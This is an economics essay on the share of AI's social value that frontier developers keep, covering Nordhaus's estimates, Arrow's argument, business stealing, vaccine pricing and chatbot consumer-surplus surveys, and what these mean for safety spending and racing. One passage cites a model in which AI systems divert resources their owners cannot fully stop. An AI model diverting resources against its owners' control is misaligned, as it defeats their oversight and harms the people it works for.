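# How much of AI's value frontier developers can capture, and what that means for safety spending

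## How an innovation's value is divided

A company that brings a new technology to market keeps part of the benefit as profit. The rest goes to customers who would have paid more than they did, competitors who copy the idea, suppliers, and employees. The fraction the innovator keeps is its capture share, which economists also call appropriability, and it has usually been small. The economist William Nordhaus put it at about 2.2 percent for American business after the Second World War, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004).

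Frontier AI developers are the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. They also decide how much to spend on preventing those models from doing damage and how quickly to release them. If they keep only a few percent of what AI is worth to the world, that is a reason to expect them to invest too little in everything, including safety. But a company that keeps little of the total can still gain a great deal by overtaking a rival, which could lead it to race too hard. Much of the damage from a bad accident could also fall on people who never bought its product, which gives the company less reason to spend on safety.

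### A product worth $100

A hypothetical AI service that checks building plans against local regulations makes society $100 better off over its lifetime, before counting any harm to outsiders.

| Who gains | What they gain | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Value of the service beyond its price | $75 |
| Rivals | $15 from copying its techniques, less $3 of profit on customers who switch | $12 |
| Suppliers | Earnings on chips and cloud services above their costs | $3 |
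| Staff | Pay above what they could earn elsewhere | $2 |
| Developer | Profit | $8 |

The users' $75 is consumer surplus, the value they get from a product beyond what they pay for it. They paid $20 but would have paid up to $95 rather than go back to checking plans by hand or with an older tool. The $15 that rivals gain by copying is a spillover, a benefit of a firm's work that goes to others who do not pay for it. Consumer surplus is also a spillover, and the gains of suppliers and staff count as spillovers for accounting purposes.

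Jones and Summers (2022) note in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* that one advance can make later ones possible, as smartphones did for ride-sharing. The table leaves out the value of these later advances. Counting it would raise the total and lower the developer's share.

The developer's $8 includes the $3 that rivals lose. This $3 is business stealing, meaning profit that a firm gains by taking customers from rivals. It adds nothing to society's total because the rivals' loss cancels it.

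The developer's capture share is therefore 8 percent. The investment earns the firm $8 (the private return) and earns everyone together $100 (the social return). Profit here excludes the ordinary return that investors could have earned elsewhere, just as the staff's entry excludes the wages they could have earned in another job.

### Revenue, profit and capture share

The developer's revenue is the $20 that users paid. Of this, $7 covered resources that had a use elsewhere (electricity, chips at cost, working hours, the investors' ordinary return), another $3 went to suppliers and $2 to staff, and $8 remained as profit. The profit margin, which is profit divided by revenue, is therefore 40 percent, higher than in most industries. The capture share is only 8 percent because it divides the same profit by what everybody gains, which is much more than what users pay. A product that is cheap to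 run and sells for far less than it is worth will have a high margin and a low capture share.

A seller can also have a low margin and keep most of the gain. Suppose a contractor builds a custom system for $85 and sells it for $90 to a customer who would have paid $91. The contractor's margin is under 6 percent, but it keeps five sixths of the $6 gain.

Revenue and profit can differ widely, and "profit" has several meanings. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, on that revenue in the first half of 2026, the company made an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for the increased value of convertible notes. On an adjusted basis, which excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts, it made a profit of $1.6 billion. The adjusted profit therefore includes value that would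 partly belong to the staff in the $100 table. None of these numbers is a capture share, because company accounts don't record what a product is worth to its users beyond the price.

### The value of one more unit of investment

A capture share describes a whole innovation, but spending decisions concern the next unit, such as another month of training, another research team, or an earlier launch. The following identity holds for that unit.

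Social value = private value + spillovers − business stealing − external harm

Private value is what the firm gains after paying for the project. External harm is damage a product does to people other than its maker, at no cost to the maker. The $100 product fits the identity: $8 of private value, plus $95 of spillovers ($75, $15, $3 and $2), minus $3 of business stealing, with external harm still at zero.

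Private value can include more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. How much weight it gives those people's interests in practice is an empirical question.

The total value can be positive or negative even when the firm's own gain stays the same. In three more hypothetical cases, a project earns its developer $5 million after costs.

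| Project ($ million) | Private value | Spillovers | Business stealing | External harm | Social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely useful improvement | 5 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| Early launch of a near-copy of a rival's model | 5 | 2 | 9 | 0 | −2 |
| Widely useful improvement that also helps fraudsters | 5 | 20 | 3 | 30 | −8 |

In the early launch, the developer spends $4 million and collects $9 million, all from customers a rival would otherwise have served. The launch uses $4 million of resources to produce $2 million of benefit to society. A developer that considers only its own profit would approve all three projects.

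A profit-seeking firm keeps investing until the last unit adds nothing to its private value. For that unit, the identity reduces to spillovers minus business stealing minus external harm. The firm has invested too little if the result is positive and too much if it is negative. A developer that keeps 3 percent of the value it creates may therefore still overinvest, if its last dollar mostly wins customers from rivals or creates risks that others bear.

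### Arrow's argument for underinvestment

The classic reason to expect a positive remainder comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow (1962), *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated invention as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Any buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost, so the inventor may soon face competition from former customers. Buyers also cannot judge what the information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have no need to pay.

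Patents let innovators capture only part of an innovation's value. In Arrow's example, tests reveal that a metal resists high heat. For the discoverer to be rewarded in full, everyone who uses the metal for that property would have to pay, and so would every later inventor whom the discovery prompts to test related metals. No workable patent law covers all of these uses, and employees who change firms also take knowledge with them. The problem is worst for basic research, because its results are used mainly in other research.

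Arrow had two further reasons to "expect a free enterprise economy to underinvest in invention and research". First, research is risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Second, information, once it exists, does the most good when it is free, but then the inventor earns nothing from it. The more successfully an inventor charges for it, the fewer people use it.

He then ignored the difficulty of charging and asked what an inventor would earn from a royalty on every use. In a made-up example, a competitive industry makes a part for $10 and sells 2 million a year at that price. Each dollar off the price would add a million sales.

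- An invention lowers the cost to $9. Manufacturers will pay a royalty of at most $1, because above that they would return to the old method. The price stays at $10, the inventor collects $2 million, and nobody else gains. The inventor keeps the whole of the realised benefit.
- An invention lowers the cost to $2. The most profitable royalty is now $5, which brings the price down to $7 and sales up to 5 million. The inventor collects $25 million, and customers gain $10.5 million that no royalty can reach without lowering the inventor's income. The inventor keeps about 70 percent.

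Arrow tentatively concluded from this that there is a bias against major inventions. The result is striking for a technology like AI because it holds even with perfect protection against copying. An established monopolist has even less incentive to invent, because part of the new profit replaces profit it already had.

The argument is limited because Arrow's model assumes away business stealing and external harm. Manufacturers earn no profit before or after the invention, so the inventor has no rival's profit to take, and the invention hurts nobody outside the market. Under these assumptions, the inventor's reward can never exceed the realised social benefit.

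### Evidence on the sign

Overinvestment becomes possible when an innovator can take profits from its rivals. Jones and Summers describe a firm that learns to make a machine slightly more cheaply than its competitors. It may take over the market and earn an enormous private return, while society gains only the small saving in cost. Research teams racing toward the same result also waste effort, because no team accounts for the work it makes redundant for the others.

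In ordinary corporate research in the United States, the benefits of knowledge spillovers have outweighed the losses from firms taking each other's customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), reviewed by Jones and Summers, used changes in federal and state tax incentives to see what happens when research becomes cheaper for some firms. They separated firms with similar technology, which can learn from each other, from firms with similar products, which can take each other's customers. After accounting for both effects, they estimated a private return of 21 percent and a social return of 55 percent. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) used data up to 2015 and found that the ratio of social to private returns on additional research had risen from about three to about four. These studies measure the performance of firms, so they leave out harm to people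 outside those firms.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, made a similar comparison for AI models, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers buy access to models from many developers. When a developer improves its model, some of the new customers come from other developers, which is business stealing. Others come from free services and minor models, which are assumed to earn rivals no profit. With about 19 percent of the market in that second group and 27 percent held by a typical leading developer, business stealing comes to (1 − 0.19 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or 0.74, of the surplus buyers receive without paying for it. Other assumptions about prices and margins gave ratios between 0.15 and 0.89, all below one. On this evidence, developers invest somewhat too little in better models, and a marginal improvement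 is worth 17 percent more to society than to the developer.

That is a thin cushion. The calculation holds rivals' strategies fixed and covers buyers who can switch easily. It also leaves out external harm, and harm worth more than 17 percent of the developer's own gain from an improvement would be enough to reverse the result. (Benefits to imitators are missing as well, and they would push the other way.)

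In models that include harm from AI, the effect of more AI capacity on welfare can differ. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) gives an example in which owners cannot fully prevent AI systems from diverting resources. An extra unit of AI capacity requires investment worth 0.200 in the model's units of welfare and gives society a benefit worth about 0.141. A small cut in capacity would therefore make people better off, even though the investment is worthwhile for its owners. If the economy has two sectors instead of one, a small cut can make people worse off.

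### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending is the money, staff, computing power or time that a developer devotes to making AI systems less likely to cause harm, including the revenue it loses by waiting. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) covers everyday safety work, which means collecting or generating more data and training a model further so that, for example, it avoids toxic language or declines to give unqualified advice. The paper does not cover catastrophic risks.

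The computing power used for safety research is easy to overlook because a developer may not be billed for it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides a developer's computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. In its illustrative baseline, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent, respectively. All three draw on the same chips, so safety research takes up computing power that could have served customers. A developer that holds back a model for more testing also risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.

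Outsiders mostly have to rely on proxies for safety spending. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated staff numbers and suggested that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. The LessWrong post *how much of ai labs research is safety* used a language model to classify companies' publications by title. It cautioned against comparing Google DeepMind with the others, because an entry in an index of papers is not equivalent to a post on a company's front page. Neither measure includes computing power or delay, so a company that gave a small safety team a great many chips would appear to neglect safety on both.

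Safety research also has large spillovers and high upfront costs, which is why *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers an undersupply likely.

### Share kept, lead over rivals, harm borne

Whether a developer spends enough on safety depends on three quantities that can move independently. The plan-checking service shows how.

The developer's share is the $8 it keeps out of the $100. That share limits what the developer can gain from the product's existence, but it gives little information about timing.

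Delaying a launch costs a developer more when its profit depends on being ahead of rivals. Suppose the developer would earn $8 even if a rival launched first, because the two services suit different customers. A month of extra testing then costs it little more than a month's income. Now suppose it would earn $8 as market leader but only $1 as runner-up. The prize for leading is then $7 more than the runner-up's expected profit. If a month's delay lowers the developer's chance of leading by 10 percentage points, its expected loss is 70 cents. If the delay lowers that chance by 50 points, the expected loss is $3.50. Contest sensitivity is how much a delay changes the chance of leading, and it can be high or low at the same capture share of 8 percent.

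The harm borne is the part of any damage that falls on the developer. If a faulty check leads to $40 of damage and the developer pays $2 through lawsuits and lost customers, the other $38 is external harm. A larger capture share does not by itself change that division, but it can matter indirectly by raising the developer's stake, which is what it has to lose in a catastrophe whether or not it wins the prize. A company with large future profits loses more if an accident ends its business.

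Gan builds the same separation into a model of racing AI companies. The companies compete on arrival date for the commercial prize. A catastrophe at any one company destroys the stakes of all of them, but each counts only its own loss when it chooses how fast to go. The companies ignore consumer surplus and the losses of everyone outside the industry.

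## How much innovators have kept in the past

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that American innovators had kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations. He examined how profit margins across American business moved with productivity, and used this to calculate how much of each improvement companies had kept as profit. Economists had already studied particular inventions and industries, but Nordhaus knew of no earlier estimate for a whole economy.

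### From a cheaper product to 2.2 percent

Suppose every firm in a competitive industry makes a product for $10 and sells it for $10. An inventor then finds a way to make it for $8. If the inventor can keep 7 percent of the saving, the price falls to $8.14, which is the new cost plus 14 cents of profit. Customers gain the other $1.86 on each unit. In general:

new price = new cost + α × (old cost − new cost)

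Here α is the share of the benefit that the inventor captures at the start. The inventor's total profit is roughly α times the percentage fall in cost times the industry's sales. Nordhaus calls this Schumpeterian profit, meaning profit above an ordinary return on the money and risk that went into the innovation.

Such profits fade as patents expire, rivals copy the idea or invent around it, and better products arrive. Nordhaus assumes they fade at a constant rate, λ, so an inventor's initial share, α, falls to α × e^(−λt) after t years. At a decay rate of 20 percent a year, an initial share of 7 percent halves in about three and a half years and drops below 1 percent within ten years.

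New innovations keep arriving while the profits from old ones fade. If productivity grows at a steady rate h, the part of the profit margin that comes from innovation settles at:

margin = α × h / (λ − h)

Faster productivity growth should therefore come with higher margins, and the strength of that relationship gives an estimate of α. Nordhaus tested it on Bureau of Labor Statistics data for American business from 1948 to 2001, excluding farming because so much of its capital is land. He measured productivity as output relative to combined labour and capital, and the margin as all income from property divided by total costs. Most of that margin is the ordinary return on capital, so the estimate depends only on how the margin changes with productivity.

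Nordhaus ran the test in eight versions, using annual figures and ten-year averages, levels and changes, and two mathematical forms for the relationship. In one of the simplest versions, the margin was 0.39 points higher when productivity growth was one percentage point higher. Multiplying 0.39 by the decay rate of 0.20 gives an initial capture of 7.8 percent. The eight estimates run from 5.9 to 10.4 percent, and he used 7 percent as his central figure. When he replaced his productivity measure with output per hour worked, the estimates ran from 4.3 to 12.1 percent.

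Nordhaus assumed the 20 percent decay rate because he could not estimate both numbers from the data at once. He chose it to fit the evidence on how long owners keep renewing their patents. Other estimates of the decay rate for research ranged from 10 to 25 percent.

The initial 7 percent overstates what the inventor keeps in the long run, because society goes on enjoying the saving after the inventor's advantage has gone. To get a lifetime figure, Nordhaus assumed that the economy grows at 3 percent a year (g) and discounted future gains at 10 percent (r). He gives the answer, 2.2 percent, without a formula, but his assumptions imply this one:

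capture share = α × (r − g) / (r − g + λ)

If an innovation saves society $100 in its first year and the saving grows in line with the economy, the whole stream of savings is worth $100 / 0.07, or $1,429, today. The inventor's share starts at $7 and is worth $7 / 0.27, or $26. That is 1.8 percent of the total, a little below the published 2.2 percent. Nordhaus may have started from 8.3 percent, the average of his eight estimates, which gives 2.2 percent.

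### How far the result moves

In the first three columns of results below, the initial capture is 7 percent, and the decay and discount rates vary. In the last column, the initial capture is the average of Nordhaus's eight estimates at each decay rate.

| Decay per year | 7% start, discount rate 5% | 7% start, discount rate 10% | 7% start, discount rate 15% | Re-estimated start, discount rate 10% |
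|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

With the same starting point, the inventor's lifetime share is almost two thirds lower in the bottom row, where copying is faster, than in the top row. This comparison is relevant to someone who thinks they know how strong a new product's initial position is but not how long it will last.

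For the historical estimate, the decay rate matters much less. The data show the total profit that accompanied innovation, and a faster decay can produce that total only if initial capture is higher. Average initial capture rises from 3.6 percent at the slowest decay to 17.4 percent at the fastest, while the lifetime share rises only from 1.5 to 2.6 percent. The discount rate has a larger effect. With the usual 20 percent decay and 8.3 percent initial capture, the lifetime share is 0.8 percent at a 5 percent discount rate and 3.1 percent at a 15 percent rate. A higher discount rate gives less weight to distant benefits, nearly all of which go to customers.

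Nordhaus's estimates of the share innovators kept ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 percent. He acknowledged that this might seem implausibly low for such an inventive economy, but American nonfinancial corporations had earned an average after-tax return of only 5.9 percent over four decades, close to their cost of capital. That left little excess profit that could have come from innovation. He estimated that Schumpeterian profits, the excess profits from innovation, made up 3.8 percent of corporate profits.

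### The dot-com bubble and the alchemist fallacy

Nordhaus used the estimate to ask whether the share prices of the late 1990s made sense. In his example, computers, software and communications make up 5 percent of a $10 trillion economy, and their productivity starts to rise by 15 percent a year at no cost. Society gains about $75 billion in the first year. If the companies could keep 90 percent of such gains for a long time, their shares would be worth $5.8 trillion more. Share values in these industries rose by about that much between 1995 and 2000.

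If innovators initially captured 7 percent of the value, the same productivity boom would have justified a rise of only $410 billion. NBER rounds the two figures to $6 trillion and $400 billion. So investors could have been right about the technology and still overpaid by a factor of 14. One of Nordhaus's footnotes gives the optimistic share as half instead of 90 percent, but 90 percent fits the ratio between the dollar amounts better.

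Nordhaus had other reasons for doubting that innovators keep a high share. New firms entered these industries easily, and imitators followed them. The online shop eToys had a good idea, but the established chain Toys "R" Us could copy it quickly, and both later went bankrupt. Information had also become much cheaper to copy. Imitating the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had once meant hiring scholars and editors, but by 2004 some digital encyclopedias were free. Nordhaus wrote that American capitalism wears Schumpeterian profits down so far that they hardly show up in national statistics.

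A revised version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), added estimates for major industries and blamed the bubble on the fallacy in its title. An alchemist who finds a simple way to turn lead into gold commits this fallacy by expecting gold to stay precious. *It's tough turning ideas into gold* (Harford, 2015) gives glass as a real example. Venice kept its glassmakers on the island of Murano and forbade them to leave the state on pain of death, but some left and took the secret with them, and glass is now cheap enough to throw away.

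Harford gives Nordhaus's estimate for the same years as 3.7 percent, but doesn't say which version it comes from. Both figures support the same conclusion about dot-com shares, but they differ enough that 2.2 percent is better treated as a rough estimate.

### Weak points in the estimate

Nordhaus divides innovators' profits by the gains from all productivity growth, but some of that growth came from publicly funded science and from public services such as better weather forecasts. Some may have needed no research. Jones and Summers mention a Swedish ironworks whose productivity rose without any formal investment. If companies' own innovations produced only half of the growth, the companies kept about 4.4 percent of the value they created.

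Trade in ideas biases the estimate in both directions. Foreign inventions raised American productivity without raising American innovators' profits, which pushes the estimate down. American inventions also benefited people abroad, and leaving out those gains pushes it up. Nordhaus could not tell which effect was larger. Official statistics also miss part of the value of new products and much of the value of better health. Including these would lower the share.

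Nordhaus's use of profits also leaves out gains that go to staff and suppliers. A bonus for a sought-after engineer is a cost in company accounts, and so is the extra margin that a supplier charges when its parts are scarce. In the $100 plan-checking example, staff and suppliers received $5 on top of the developer's $8, but Nordhaus would count only the $8. That is the right number for studying shareholders' incentives, but it understates what everyone involved in producing the innovation gained.

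His method also misses profit that does not vary with productivity growth. For example, a company that innovated decades ago and still earns a steady premium from its position raises the average margin but does not strengthen the link between margins and growth.

Booms and recessions could also distort the result, because productivity and profits tend to rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to invention. When Nordhaus tried to track margins from year to year, this problem led to results implying that innovators' profits grew as their innovations aged, so he dropped those results. But the business cycle does not seem to have inflated his main estimates. Ten-year averages, which smooth out most of the cycle, gave higher figures (9.1 to 10.4 percent initially) than the annual data (5.9 to 7.8 percent).

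The 2.2 percent figure is an average, which is the main difficulty in applying it to a particular technology. The average would be the same if nine tenths of the gains came from industries that keep 1 percent and one tenth from industries that keep 13 percent. Nordhaus contrasts drug companies, which appear to keep a substantial part of the value of new medicines, with farming, where rapid productivity growth has not made farmers or equipment makers especially profitable.

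Data on copying help to explain such differences. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators spent about 65 percent as much as the innovator and took about 70 percent as long. Rivals still copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. Firms estimated that a patent typically added 30 percent to the cost of copying a drug, but only about 10 percent in chemicals and 7 percent in electronics and machinery.

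For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as developing the original. Often the innovator had practical know-how, gained from related products, that no patent disclosed. A technology can therefore be hard to imitate even when its legal protection is weak.

### Evidence from case studies and company data

Economists have more often measured rates of return than capture shares. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1977), in *Social and Private Rates of Return from Industrial Innovations*, examined 17 innovations, most of them routine improvements. They estimated how much each had lowered the cost of supplying a product and what that saving was worth to buyers. They adjusted for the innovator's pricing, the profits lost on products that the innovation displaced, and the cost of research that failed or was done by other organisations. The median annual return on the investment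 was 56 percent for society and 25 percent for the innovating firm.

The National Science Foundation paid for two repeat studies of 20 innovations each. In one, the median returns were 70 percent for society and 36 percent for the firm. In the other, they were 99 and 24 percent. Mansfield also obtained the records of one of America's largest companies, which had listed its innovations and their effect on profits every year from 1960 to 1972. The company earned a 19 percent return on all its innovative work, and the return to society was at least about twice that.

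The company's records matter because they include its failures. Jones and Summers object that case studies rarely cover failed projects, which can make research look more rewarding than it is. Mansfield saw no obvious bias in the original 17 innovations, although they were not a random sample. He thought studies of this kind were too weak to support policy conclusions by themselves.

Large samples of companies avoid the problem of hand-picked cases. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) distinguished knowledge spillovers from business stealing by comparing the technical fields where firms held patents with the industries where they made their sales.

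Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, applied the method to 1,985 firms, nearly three times as many as the earlier study. At the typical firm, annual output was 2.345 times the accumulated stock of research. Raising that stock by 1 percent raised the firm's own output by 0.015 percent. When all firms with related technology did more research, each percentage point of increase raised a firm's output by 0.231 percent. The social return adds the two effects:

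2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 percent

The private return leaves out the benefit to other firms and adds the output that the innovator takes from competitors, for which the estimate is 0.043:

2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6 percent

About three quarters of the private return was therefore a transfer from rivals, so the private return is not simply part of the social return. Without business stealing, the private return would have been only 3.5 percent. The 0.043 figure assumes that half of the damage to rivals' market value came from lost output and half from lower prices.

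The private return had fallen from 20.7 percent in the earlier study because a firm's own research now appeared to add less to its output. In the data on companies' market value, knowledge spillovers looked about 48 percent larger and losses to rivals about 38 percent smaller during the dot-com boom. The data on patents and productivity showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Lucking and colleagues attribute the pattern to investors' enthusiasm for research-intensive firms.

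### The social return to a dollar of research

Regressions on company data largely miss benefits that arrive decades later or in distant industries. Jones and Summers avoid this by treating the whole economy as one case study. They imagine that a country stops all research for one year and then resumes exactly where it left off. It saves a year's research budget, but from then on it reaches every level of income a year late. The benefit per dollar of research is:

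(growth rate / discount rate) / research spending as a share of GDP

If US income per person grows 1.8 percent a year, research spending is 2.7 percent of GDP and the discount rate is 5 percent, each dollar spent on research produces (0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027, or $13.30, of benefit. This figure accounts for failed projects, duplicated work and losses to competitors, because these all affect either total spending or total income.

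It also gives research the credit for all growth in income per person, so Jones and Summers tested several corrections, starting each time from the $13.30:

| Change to the calculation | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Discount rate of 10% | $6.70 |
| Benefits arrive after 10 years | $8.10 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Add companies' net investment in new equipment and buildings to the cost | $5.30 |
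| Add all the capital needed to keep pace with growth | $4.00 |

If half of all productivity growth needed no investment, the last figure would fall to $2, still twice the cost. Correcting for unmeasured product quality, health and benefits to other countries would raise the figures. A more recent evidence review, Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), gives a similar range of £5 to £20 of social value for each pound spent on R&D.

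These numbers describe the average dollar of research but do not show who receives the benefit. A country's ratio could be 13.3 whether its inventors kept all of the benefit or none of it.

### Why a ratio of returns is not a capture share

Mansfield's 25 percent and 56 percent are rates of return, which measure how fast an investment pays off, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the share of value that innovators keep. The 45 percent that results is twenty times Nordhaus's figure, but the two results don't conflict in this way because Nordhaus measures how the total gain is divided.

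Suppose a company invests $100 in a project that benefits society by $56 a year indefinitely, a social return of 56 percent. The company's own return is 25 percent. It could earn this as $25 a year forever, or as $45 in the first year with profits falling by 20 percent a year after that. The share of the value it captures depends on which pattern its profits follow. The share also depends on the ordinary return investors could earn elsewhere, because only profit above that return counts.

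| Company's profits | Ordinary return | Company's net gain | Society's net gain | Capture share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last for ever | 10% | $150 | $460 | 33% |
| Fade by 20% a year | 10% | $50 | $460 | 11% |
| Last for ever | 20% | $25 | $180 | 14% |
| Fade by 20% a year | 20% | $12.50 | $180 | 7% |

The same pair of returns is consistent with innovators capturing from 7 to 33 percent of the value, even in an example without business stealing. Social benefits that grow over time, as Nordhaus assumes, would lower these shares further.

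The cost of the research explains much of what remains of the gap. At the 10 percent discount rate that Nordhaus used, Jones and Summers's method gives $6.70 of benefit per dollar. Investors who pay for the research need that dollar back with an ordinary return, and this alone takes 15 percent of the benefit. Nordhaus starts counting only after they have been repaid. If they then keep 2.2 percent of the remaining $5.70, they have received about 17 percent of the gross benefit in all. (This is on the high side for the economy as a whole, because governments pay for part of the research and expect no profit from it.)

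Lucking and colleagues estimate the returns to additional research. Nordhaus's average instead covers whole innovations, and it helps in judging what their developers' shares might reasonably be worth.

### Covid-19 vaccines

Vaccines are among the few products with both a published price and a careful estimate of their value to society. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) estimated that enough manufacturing capacity for 3 billion courses a year was worth $17.4 trillion, or about $5,800 for each course of annual capacity. Producers were charging between $6 and $40 per course. The estimate assumed that the pandemic was costing the world $1 trillion a month, twice the loss in GDP alone, to allow for damage to health and education.

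The price was therefore between 0.1 and 0.7 percent of the value. Counting only lost GDP halves the value and raises the upper figure to 1.4 percent. The companies' share was even lower, because part of the price covered production costs.

This is an extreme case for several reasons. Political pressure held prices far below what buyers would have paid. Governments had also signed contracts before the trials were complete and carried part of the companies' risk. The $5,800 figure is the average value of all the capacity together, compared with having none. No single company added that much value, because others would have supplied vaccines without it.

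It is fairer to judge one producer's decision to expand by the value of the extra capacity. Castillo and colleagues estimated that capacity for another billion courses would be worth $989 per course if it opened in April 2021 and $576 if it opened in July. Prices of $6 to $40 are between 0.6 and 7 percent of these values. The estimates were forecasts from early 2021 and depend on how much of the planned capacity materialised. The extra billion would have been worth about twice as much if existing capacity had been 2 billion courses instead of 3 billion.

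The contracts also gave producers little reason to hurry. A company with a fixed order at a fixed price could earn the same revenue and save money by building a smaller factory and delivering more slowly. A three-month delay cost society $413 per course by this estimate, but it might have cost the producer almost nothing.

### A range for a new technology

When little is known about a new technology, a reasonable starting estimate is that innovators will keep 1 to 10 percent of its lifetime benefit to society, after costs, and most likely 2 to 4 percent. The lower end allows for rapid copying, a low discount rate or large benefits that official statistics miss, and the upper end allows for unusually slow imitation. The 2.2 and 3.7 percent attributed to Nordhaus fall within the 2 to 4 percent range, and the 4.4 percent that results from crediting companies with half of productivity growth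 is just above it. Pay and supplier profits would be additional.

Under Nordhaus's formula, with his growth and discount rates, a developer that captures 25 percent of the benefit at first keeps about 10 percent of the lifetime benefit if its advantage decays by 10 percent a year, and under 4 percent if it decays by 40 percent. Even a developer that starts with 90 percent keeps only 37 percent at the slower rate of decay. A forecast that this developer keeps half would require it to lose less than 6 percent of its advantage each year.

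## How much AI developers capture today

The best estimate so far is that Americans get about $12 of value from AI chatbots, beyond what they pay, for every dollar that consumers worldwide spend on them. The companies' revenue would then be about 8 percent of the total value, and their profit much less. That estimate covers only consumers, but Anthropic and OpenAI now earn most of their revenue from businesses, where there is much less evidence on how much users gain.

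### What chatbots are worth to consumers

For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 2,000 American adults who used AI tools in March 2026 and kept 1,908 of the responses. They asked each person to accept or refuse a single offer, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, to give up all such tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month.

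The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers. It can be written as:

share of users who refuse $p = 1 / (1 + (p / m)^β)

Here m is the median valuation, the offer that half of users would refuse, and β sets how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The median was $11.48, and the published results imply a β of about 0.41. On this curve, 73 percent of users would refuse $1, 51 percent would refuse $10, 29 percent would refuse $100 and 18 percent would refuse $500.

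The area under the curve between $0 and $500 gives the mean valuation, $124.50 a month. This is the average of the smallest payments that users would accept, with anyone who would refuse $500 counted at exactly $500. About 115.33 million Americans aged 18 to 64 use these tools, so the total is:

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172.3 billion a year

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that the payment people demand to give up a product equals their consumer surplus, because they also stop paying for the product. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and would need at least $50 to go without the service for a month values it at $70 a month.

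The lab's July 2026 survey put the surplus at $183 billion, 58 percent more than a year earlier. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, and the growth since then came from new users.

### From consumer surplus to a share

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with $14.2 billion of revenue. The table shows the companies' share as that revenue divided by the sum of revenue and surplus. The paper reports the $172 billion, but not the percentages or the sensitivity checks in the other three rows.

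| Value per user per month | US surplus per year | Revenue as a share of surplus plus revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Median, $11.48 | $16 billion | 47% |
| Mean with a $500 cap, $124.50 | $172 billion | 8% |
| Same curve with a $1,000 cap, about $200 | $280 billion | 5% |
| Mean multiplied by 3.5, $436 | $603 billion | 2% |

The median ignores how much the keenest users gain, so it is the wrong number for calculating a total. The gap between the top two rows shows how much the total depends on those users. On the fitted curve, the 29 percent who would refuse $100 account for about nine tenths of the surplus. But the curve is least reliable for them. It implies that 18 percent of users would refuse $500, while only 12 percent of those offered $500 did, so it may overstate their surplus. The cap may understate it, since some of that 12 percent might have refused much more than $500.

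The last row allows for the trade being hypothetical. People may answer carelessly when they don't have to go through with a trade, and their answers can be too low as well as too high. Collis reports in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* that valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times as high when the offers were real. AI users may not behave the same way.

Another doubt about the $172 billion is that Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people what they would accept to give up the tools, rather than what they would pay for them. This is standard practice when respondents already have the product, but people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Developers can charge only what people are willing to pay, so part of the $172 billion may be value that no pricing scheme could capture.

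The revenue figure is a worldwide forecast for 2025 by the research firm Gartner, while the surplus is for the United States in early 2026. American revenue alone would give a lower share. The paper describes the $14.2 billion as consumer revenue, but the title of Gartner's press release refers to "end-user spending on generative AI models", which could include businesses. Nearly half of the respondents also used AI at work, so the surplus may include some value from business use.

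Collis had earlier compared American surplus with American revenue. A surplus of $97 billion and revenue of about $7 billion left consumers with 93 percent of the value, which is close to the later result. (Collis's slides date the survey to the end of 2024, while the paper gives the same average valuation, $98, for July 2025.)

Revenue has grown since then. OpenAI's worldwide sales to customers other than businesses were a little under $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or up to $20 billion a year. OpenAI's consumer revenue alone is therefore at most 10 percent of the July surplus of $183 billion.

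Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their result as consistent with Nordhaus's finding that innovators kept about 3 percent of the value they created. The two results are less similar than they look, because Nordhaus measured profit rather than revenue. If developers kept 15 cents of each dollar of consumer revenue as profit, a revenue share of 8 percent would mean a profit share of about 1 percent.

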